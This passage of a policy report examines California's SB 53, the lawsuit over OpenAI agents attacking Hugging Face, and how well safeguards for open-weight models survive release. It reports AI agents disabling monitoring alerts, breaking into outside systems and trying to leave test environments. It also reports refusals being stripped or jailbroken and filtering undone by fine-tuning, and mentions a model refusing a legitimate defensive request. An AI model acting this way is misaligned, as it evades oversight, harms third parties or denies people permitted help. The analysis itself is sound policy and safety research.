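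A later disclosure may fit the fourth kind better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. A lawyer would still have to show that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had increased.

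The same gap exists in New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena point out that both states' laws define a critical safety incident in the same terms as California's. The federal FRONTIER Act would have required a report on a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

They also object to these definitions because the law requires a report only if an incident both involved deception and signalled a greater danger, and a developer often cannot tell whether it did until somebody has investigated. They would rather developers reported any unexpected event that reveals an advanced hacking or biological capability or a security failure. Developers could send a short notice first and the details later, and state agencies could adjust the rules as they learned which events mattered.

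The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some threshold is reasonable, since an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But the current threshold also excludes an autonomous attack on another company's servers, which is not trivial.

### What the state has received

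No report to California about the Hugging Face attack is publicly known, but OpenAI may have filed one. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request, and a developer can choose to report an incident that falls below the reporting threshold. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but does not say which ones.

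The first official indication of what developers have reported should come in 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will combine and anonymise the information, so it may show how many incidents developers reported but not who was responsible.

Until then, even legislators have little evidence to judge by. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also noted that when the legislature passed the law, no frontier company had experienced anything that met its thresholds. If the Office of Emergency Services receives no reports, that could therefore mean that developers are hiding incidents, or just that the definition is too narrow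 to cover them.

If the law had covered the attack, its reporting deadline would have made little difference to the public. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, but OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. The deadline would matter more for incidents that the victim doesn't notice.

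### The lawsuit of 16 November

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November. He relies on two older bodies of law: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

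Press accounts of the complaint do not mention SB 53, but the act could still matter to the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Some of the alleged conduct also resembles conduct that SB 53 addresses. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), which carries the National Public Radio report, says the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and discouraging employees from speaking up. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

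The state says in its complaint that OpenAI reported to Bonta's office more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and that some may have been minor. The figure came from an investigation by the attorney general, and no SB 53 report is known to have revealed it.

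Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI companies have found. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models broke into outside systems, which supports his point that other companies have the problem too. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

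The state is asking for small fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a single violation. The court might count violations differently. The state is also asking it to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

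Critics of SB 53 can reasonably cite the suit to argue that California could act against a careless developer before the law existed. But such suits usually come after the damage, and this one took four months to file even though the victim had published its own account within days.

### How long the Australian government waited

The complaint includes a June 2026 incident, according to IBTimes UK, in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. The data apparently came from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent seems to have opened the files on 18 June, and the Australian government seems to have learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, but press accounts of the complaint confirm neither date.

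An open-weight model that trailed by four months would have reached the same capability around 18 October. The Australian government would then have had 38 days to prepare for similar agents that anyone could run, instead of about 122. The loss of preparation time may have been smaller than this suggests, because the four-month estimate compares released models, and an agent running on an unreleased model could have been further ahead.

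The delay mattered to Australia whether or not an open-weight model was close behind. For 84 days the government could not check what the agent had read, close the security hole it had used or tell patients whose records might be affected. Another incident took even longer to become public. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, at least three months earlier.

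SB 53 would not have shortened either delay. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the incidents probably were not reportable under the act. The 15-day deadline also runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI found many of its incidents only when it reviewed past activity after July. Even a prompt report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The act lists who the state may forward reports to, and the list does not include foreign governments or the owners of systems that a model has entered.

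### What OpenAI asked California to change

A reporting deadline is of little use if the developer isn't monitoring its agents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

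OpenAI wants the monitoring to look for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This kind of conduct occurred at Hugging Face and, if the complaint is right, on the Australian websites. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls. Both would be conduct duties that apply before a developer releases anything. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked on 3 August for a different rule, one forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

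OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and its later change of mind has drawn suspicion. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. The moat would be a problem mainly if California extended the rules beyond the large developers that bear most of SB 53's duties today.

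However, OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a meaningful amount of computing power. If a law imposed similar burdens on every large American developer, open-weight followers might catch up sooner.

Politico reported that the legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made its request and that the changes might not pass in time. Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, believes that his earlier one, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Mission Local also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode as saying that SB 1047 would have required companies to do more to prevent losses of control. Neither claim can be tested, but SB 1047's audits would at least have let outsiders check a company's safeguards without the company's invitation.

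### Why an open-weight rival would not have changed the outcome

OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, on its own computers and with a prototype that outsiders could not reach. The futility argument rests on the assumption that a criminal who cannot get help from a leading model will get it from an open-weight one, but no criminal was involved in this attack. If a Chinese company had published the weights of an equally capable model the day before, OpenAI's agents would have done the same damage, and better monitoring at OpenAI could have prevented just as much of it.

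As followers catch up, a law that binds only the leading developer can prevent the same number of incidents but a smaller share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has 80 incidents a year, ten followers have 20 each, and the law halves the leader's incidents. It then prevents 40 of 280 incidents. If the followers' incidents double, it still prevents 40, but out of 480.

This argument supports conduct duties in general more than it supports SB 53. The act already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. That duty had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened. It covers only catastrophic risks and lets the company choose its safeguards, so a developer can comply and still monitor its agents poorly. A specific duty to monitor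 agents could have helped in OpenAI's case, because the first irregular activity occurred about two months before the attack.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Followers' models can cause the same kinds of incident, and the people running them will often have no duty to report them. Suppose a business downloads an open-weight model and gives it a task, and the model breaks into a supplier's network without the business noticing. SB 53 places no duty on the business, and the model's developer would probably never hear of the break-in. California's separate law on stolen data might require the supplier to disclose the breach, but the supplier might not know that an AI model was responsible.

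Probably no one would work out what had happened, either. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous system had attacked it, but learned whose system it was only because OpenAI checked its records of its agents' activity. When someone runs a downloaded model on private servers, no developer has such records.

Followers' models already show signs of similar behavior. The Vanguard USA reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Mistral disclosed that its open-weight Large 4 had tried to go beyond its test environment. In both cases, a company was monitoring the model and chose to disclose what it found. OpenAI writes that the risks "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories".

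## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Defenders of frontier safety laws argue that by the time followers catch up, the leading developers will have tested safeguards that others can copy. Whether an open-weight developer can use a safeguard depends mainly on where the safeguard acts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sorts technical safeguards by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. The table simplifies this scheme and adds closed-service safeguards, which the paper omits because anyone with the weights can switch them off.

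| Where the safeguard acts | Examples | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removing texts on dangerous subjects | It lasts until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Trained model | Refusals, "unlearning" of dangerous knowledge | Every copy has it at first, but further training removes it cheaply |
| Service around the model | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, account checks | It works only where a host chooses to run it |
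| Before release | Worst-case tests, release in stages, the decision to withhold | It can no longer change what people have downloaded |

### Safeguards in the service

A developer can publish a closed service's filters along with the weights, and a hospital or bank may choose to use them. But a criminal will run the weights without the filters, and the developer cannot monitor use or check accounts because no requests reach it.

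In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Open weights can even weaken the safeguards on closed services. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model without a provider watching and find weaknesses in similar closed models.

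### Safeguards in the trained model

Refusal training is easy to remove from open weights, so researchers have looked for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The inventors of these unlearning methods often report that the methods withstand further training on thousands of examples meant to restore the knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the methods, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of text. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models and likewise found that defences added after the main training mostly failed.

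These safeguards can also fail without an attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest methods, which scrambles how a model processes harmful text. When they fine-tuned the protected model on general text unrelated to biology, the protection quickly stopped working, probably because these methods hide knowledge without erasing it. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

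### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* is mainly about a different approach, which is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Researchers from EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats.

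A simple program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents used in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

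The test questions covered subjects such as virology, as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The standard set of four-way multiple-choice questions was a poor measure, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The revised test therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model does not see the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

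The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the subject removed from their training data. That is more than ten times what the methods applied after training withstood. The researchers saw no drop in scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, although the filter had removed many harmless documents.

The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer, so a user could get around some of the protection by connecting the model to a search tool. Adding the scrambling method helped, but no defence in the study held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Search access may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. The researchers also tried teaching the models false facts about biological threats,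 but this often raised their scores.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Later work confirms that filtering keeps knowledge out, but gives less reason to expect the effect to last. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, so that one dangerous passage would not remove a whole article from the training data. Their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute. An unfiltered model could have matched their largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, since an unfiltered model would have needed about 1/30 of the compute to match the result.

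Restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens in the token-filtered model as in a model treated with unlearning. With whole-document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, far below the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*. The filtered models lost a little ability in biology, the field nearest to medicine, and none in more distant ones. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford also found that token filtering made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions.

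In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training the model to be worse at predicting medical text, the unwanted subject, while it learned everything else. They took one step of this kind after every 50 ordinary training steps. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to restore a one-billion-parameter model's ability to predict medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times for their smallest model to 20 times for their largest. General text prediction barely suffered, but the model became noticeably worse at answering biology questions.

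The clearest warning that fine-tuning can undo data filtering comes from models that work with proteins instead of language. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without data on viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model the computing cost at most about $80.

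| Experiment | Largest model | Fine-tuning it withstood, or that undid it | Cost to ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and similar methods, reviewed by Casper and colleagues | Varies | Undone within several hundred steps | Large for the methods that last longest |
| Biology filtering, by O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Withstood 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens | None seen on unrelated tests |
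| Token filtering of medicine, by Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Undone with 13 times as many tokens as unlearning | Slightly worse at biology |
| Filtering plus suppression of medicine, by Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Undone with 2.09 million tokens | Worse at biology, little change in general text prediction |
| Viral protein filtering, by Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Undone for $47 to $79 | Almost none on other proteins |

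These results are hard to compare because the researchers define recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. The two medical studies tested whether it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. It might do that partly by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which could explain why filtering looks so much weaker in those studies.

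### The price of undoing a filter

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls filtering training data uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But an attacker can still teach the model that capability. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

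A larger model would cost more to attack. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. As a rough illustration, the same share of training compute for a model trained with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would cost about $18,000 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume. Their largest protein model needed up to 0.4%, which would cost about $130,000 at this scale. Glarou and Jaggi's share for filtering alone would cost less than $200. No experiment has come near this size, and the studies reach different conclusions about whether the share rises or falls as models grow. Still, a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford even the highest of these sums.

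Replacing the missing data may be harder than getting the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless questions and documents they used for research cost over $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material would need rarer expertise. For protein models, however, most of the relevant sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the data. Filtering therefore protects best against someone who has the weights but neither the missing texts nor the expertise to write them.

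### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also test before release how dangerous a model would become if an attacker modified it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

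The comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. The hacking version hardly improved on the original and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

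According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company considered two questions when deciding whether to release the model. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune it to OpenAI's High capability level, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

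The second comparison was somewhat biased against gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training. But they also did not train gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which might have made it more dangerous. They warn that comparing new models only with other open-weight ones could lead to the "risk creep" that worries critics of marginal-risk clauses.

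The result of a worst-case test also goes out of date. The study supports the release of one model in August 2025, when OpenAI judged that even its best models were well below its High level for hacking. Open-weight models have since matched closed models from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, so the same test on a leading open-weight model today could produce a different result. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

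In the same study, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss and had not cut o4-mini's data in this way. Halving the data is much milder than removing nearly all of it, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and the two models may have differed in other ways. But the result shows that a developer can truthfully say it filtered its data even when the filtering made little difference.

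### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has worked poorly against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Knowing how to handle a particular virus is precise knowledge of this kind. But much of what makes a model good at hacking is general skill in programming, using networks and carrying out long plans, which it learns from material that no developer would want to remove.

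OpenAI's experiment supports this explanation. When the version trained for hacking failed, it was usually because it managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools or stopped too soon. It had web access but mostly didn't use it, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Lack of knowledge about hacking was not the main limit on its performance, so removing more of that knowledge would probably not have made it much safer.

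Filtering hacking material would also do more collateral damage. In the medical experiments, filtering did the most damage to the most closely related field. The fields closest to hacking are software engineering and computer defence, which are among the main uses of these models. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence at all.

One possible alternative is to keep the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. The experiments in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) did this for four fields, including cybersecurity. A developer could offer the complete model to vetted customers and publish it without that part, much as Mistral kept back its specialised hacking variant of Large 4. But the cybersecurity material in the experiments was academic papers on topics such as networks and cryptography. Knowledge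 from such papers is easier to isolate than the practical skill of breaking into a system, which overlaps with ordinary programming.

This is a problem for the defenders' case, because leading developers' clearest warnings have been about hacking, while the most durable safeguard for open weights works best against a different danger.

### What followers can take over

Evaluations are the easiest safeguard to pass on. Once a leading developer or a government institute works out how to test for a dangerous skill, anyone with the weights can run the test, including outsiders who do not trust the developer. Releasing the weights makes testing easier, because outsiders can then try their own hostile fine-tuning. But only a test run before release can lead the developer to withhold the model.

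A follower can also adopt a leader's data filtering, but only if it learns of the danger early enough, because filtering has to happen before training. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again. If a leader discloses a new danger four months before a follower publishes its model, the follower may already have trained on the relevant material. It could still test the model and delay the release, or filter the data for its next model.

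Followers also need to know what worked. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, but not the dangerous documents they had removed. They found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. A law could require those details, but SB 53 does not.

Only some access controls can be applied to open-weight models. A company that hosts one can copy a leading developer's filters and account checks, and a developer can offer a model through its own service for a few weeks before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases because they let a developer see unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. They also describe ways to identify a model from marks in its weights or from its similarity to other models. These methods could help investigators trace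 a modified copy after an incident, but would not stop anyone from using it.

Frontier safety laws deserve little credit for these methods so far. OpenAI published its worst-case study the month before Newsom signed SB 53, and Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b used too little training compute to reach either law's threshold. The work on filtering came from a government institute, universities, EleutherAI and a researcher at Anthropic, and none of it appears to have been done to meet a legal duty. The EU's rules could change this for the largest open-weight models, because a serious evaluation under Article 55 would have to include hostile fine-tuning.

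## Whether open-weight developers adopt the same practices

The leading developers have published tests and safeguards that others could copy. By June 2026, however, four of the main open-weight developers, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, had not published a safety framework. Later that year, Z.ai and Mistral took some of the leaders' precautions before publishing the weights of their strongest models. It is unclear whether SB 53 or the EU AI Act influenced those decisions.

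### How a practice could spread

Safety practices could pass from regulated developers to others in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Channel | What would show it at work |
|---|---|
| Sales in a regulated market | A developer changes its practices when it enters the market, or when the rules take effect there |
| Published methods | A developer uses a test or safeguard soon after a leader describes it, and cites the leader |
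| Shared standards | Developers in different countries run the same tests and report the results in the same form |
| International commitments | Companies that signed do more than similar companies that did not |
| Domestic law | Practices follow the home country's rules, even where those differ from California's or the EU's |
| Customers' demands | Safeguards appear first in products for customers who ask for them, such as banks |

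Some of these channels would work even if no law applied to the leading developers. OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b before SB 53 was signed, and any later developer could have copied the method. Such copying is an effect of a law only if the law made a leading developer publish something it would otherwise have kept private.

Customers can also push developers away from safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 in July 2026 after a commercial frontier model refused to help it defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A developer that wants customers with legitimate requests like this one has a commercial reason to make its models refuse less.

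### What the open-weight developers publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published the broadest comparison of developers' practices, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. All five American companies had published safety frameworks, but the three Chinese companies and Mistral had not. Those four received an F for risk assessment because they gave the panel little or nothing to assess.

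The table combines the panel's findings, the tests and releases described in earlier sections, and Z.ai's actions in August. The panel did not grade Moonshot.

| Developer | Safety framework by June 2026 | Own tests of dangerous capabilities | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published | Trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it | SecureBio's biology tests, before release |
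| Meta | Published | Some, but none for manipulation | Some |
| Mistral | None published | Tested how often Large 4 refuses malicious hacking requests | Security companies and state authorities, before it published Large 4's weights |
| Z.ai | None published | Published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 | Security partners before it published GLM-5.3's weights, CAISI afterwards |
| Alibaba | None published | Little or nothing for the panel to assess | Cohere, which ran Qwen3.8 in an isolated test |
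| DeepSeek | None published | Little or nothing for the panel to assess | CAISI, after V4 Pro's release |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Not graded | AISI and CAISI jointly, on Kimi K3's hacking ability |

Government institutes and other outsiders ran most of the tests of Chinese models on their own initiative. Defenders can learn from these tests what a model can do, but the tests are weak evidence that its developer has adopted the leading developers' practices.

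Incident reporting is harder to compare. Mistral disclosed that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its test environment. The panel credited Alibaba with properly addressing a case in which an agent acted without permission, and found that Z.ai had some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. These separate disclosures and judgements don't share a definition of an incident, so a company with more known incidents may just be more open about them.

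Even less is known about security, since none of the index's 37 indicators deals specifically with how companies protect unreleased weights from theft.

The index is an imperfect measure of the practices these laws require. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is how it lobbies on regulation, so the overall grade partly reflects the institute's own views. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant, but they cover whole companies and their main models, so OpenAI's grade mostly reflects closed models and is weak evidence about gpt-oss. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, and some of those three companies' grades may be low because they didn't report work they do in private.

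The leading developers' own safety practices are incomplete. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run a trial measuring how much its flagship model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The institute's panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their earlier commitments to pause, and any followers that imitated them might do the same.

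### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

In 2026, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched leading models in safeguards as well as abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that on hacking and biology tasks GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by just a few months. But it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could serve both research and harm. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

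Users can remove refusals from downloaded weights, but refusals still help show whether a developer has adopted the leaders' practices. Training a model to refuse obvious requests takes few resources and is well understood, and a developer can also filter requests on its own service. If Z.ai had followed the leaders' practice on these dangers, GLM-5.2 should have refused at least some of the tasks.

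A model that refuses every hacking task is useless to people defending a network, as Hugging Face discovered, so a high refusal rate is not the right target either. A fairer test would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count how often each model answers the harmless requests and refuses the harmful ones.

Closed models' safeguards can fail too. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of prompts that could get past those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a wide range of requests.

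Other comparisons, each with its own problems, also find that open-weight models have weaker safeguards. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on safety than all three open-weight models, by a wider margin when an automated attacker adapted its approach to the model. Nemotron comes from the American company Nvidia, so the weakness isn't confined to Chinese developers. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from the security firm Superagent, which said that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist".

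*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores models on the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 averaged 79.7, with a worst-case score of 58.0, while its predecessor GLM-5 averaged 82.9, with a worst-case score of 61.4. Higher scores evidently mean safer models, since worst-case scores are lower than averages, so the newer model did slightly worse. A difference of about three points may not mean much, but the scores don't suggest that Z.ai's models were becoming safer by the Code's standards in the first half of 2026.

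GLM-5.2 may have acquired some of the leaders' abilities directly from their models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the claim is right, GLM-5.2 acquired the abilities without the refusals. A developer can do this by leaving refusals out of the answers it trains on.

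### What Z.ai did before releasing GLM-5.3

Z.ai handled its next model differently. On 14 August 2026 it said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

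This resembles OpenAI's programme for verified security professionals and Anthropic's decision in April to limit Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. Z.ai also published its own hacking scores for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai had reported none for GLM-5.2, as CAISI noted in its assessment of that model.

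The new model also refused harmful requests more often than the previous one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3, as released, refused them about as often as Anthropic's models. SaferAI and Anthropic used different tasks, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but going from no refusals to roughly the rate of Anthropic's models in one release suggests that Z.ai changed its training.

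These refusals were easy to defeat. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. After the researchers altered the weights to remove the refusals, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of requests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their summary that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" leaves out its refusals of plain requests, although the altered version matters more for misuse.

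Z.ai's partners also had only two weeks to use GLM-5.3 before everyone else could have it. The model was similar in strength to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became widely available.

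Z.ai copied the form of a staged release and some of the safeguards, but not the option of withholding the weights until defenders had finished. Closed developers lose little by withholding their weights, since they can keep selling access, whereas an open-weight developer that does so for months gives up much of what attracts its users.

Mistral took its own precautions with Large 4 in October. It has also released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. Leading closed developers use similar filters on their services, so Mistral may have adopted the method from them, although it could have developed the idea independently.

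### International promises and shared standards

Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, and Mistral signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either company. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, had none either.

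In December 2024 an industry alliance in China drew up its own safety commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek. The institute's panel gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing commitments of this kind, but one panel member dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Still, Chinese developers were making safety promises before SB 53 was introduced in January 2025.

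A Chinese research institute has gone much further. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a long technical report applying a risk framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. An updated version (2026), published in February, tests models for hacking ability and for the ability to copy themselves when computing resources are limited, and examines how AI agents behave when they interact. The laboratory proposes ways to reduce these dangers and says it has tested these methods.

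These are the same kinds of danger that American developers' frameworks cover. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites both the Shanghai report and OpenAI's worst-case study, so researchers in different countries seem to be forming shared standards and adopting one another's methods. But almost a year after the first Shanghai report, the institute found no comparable framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, the companies that publish the most capable Chinese models.

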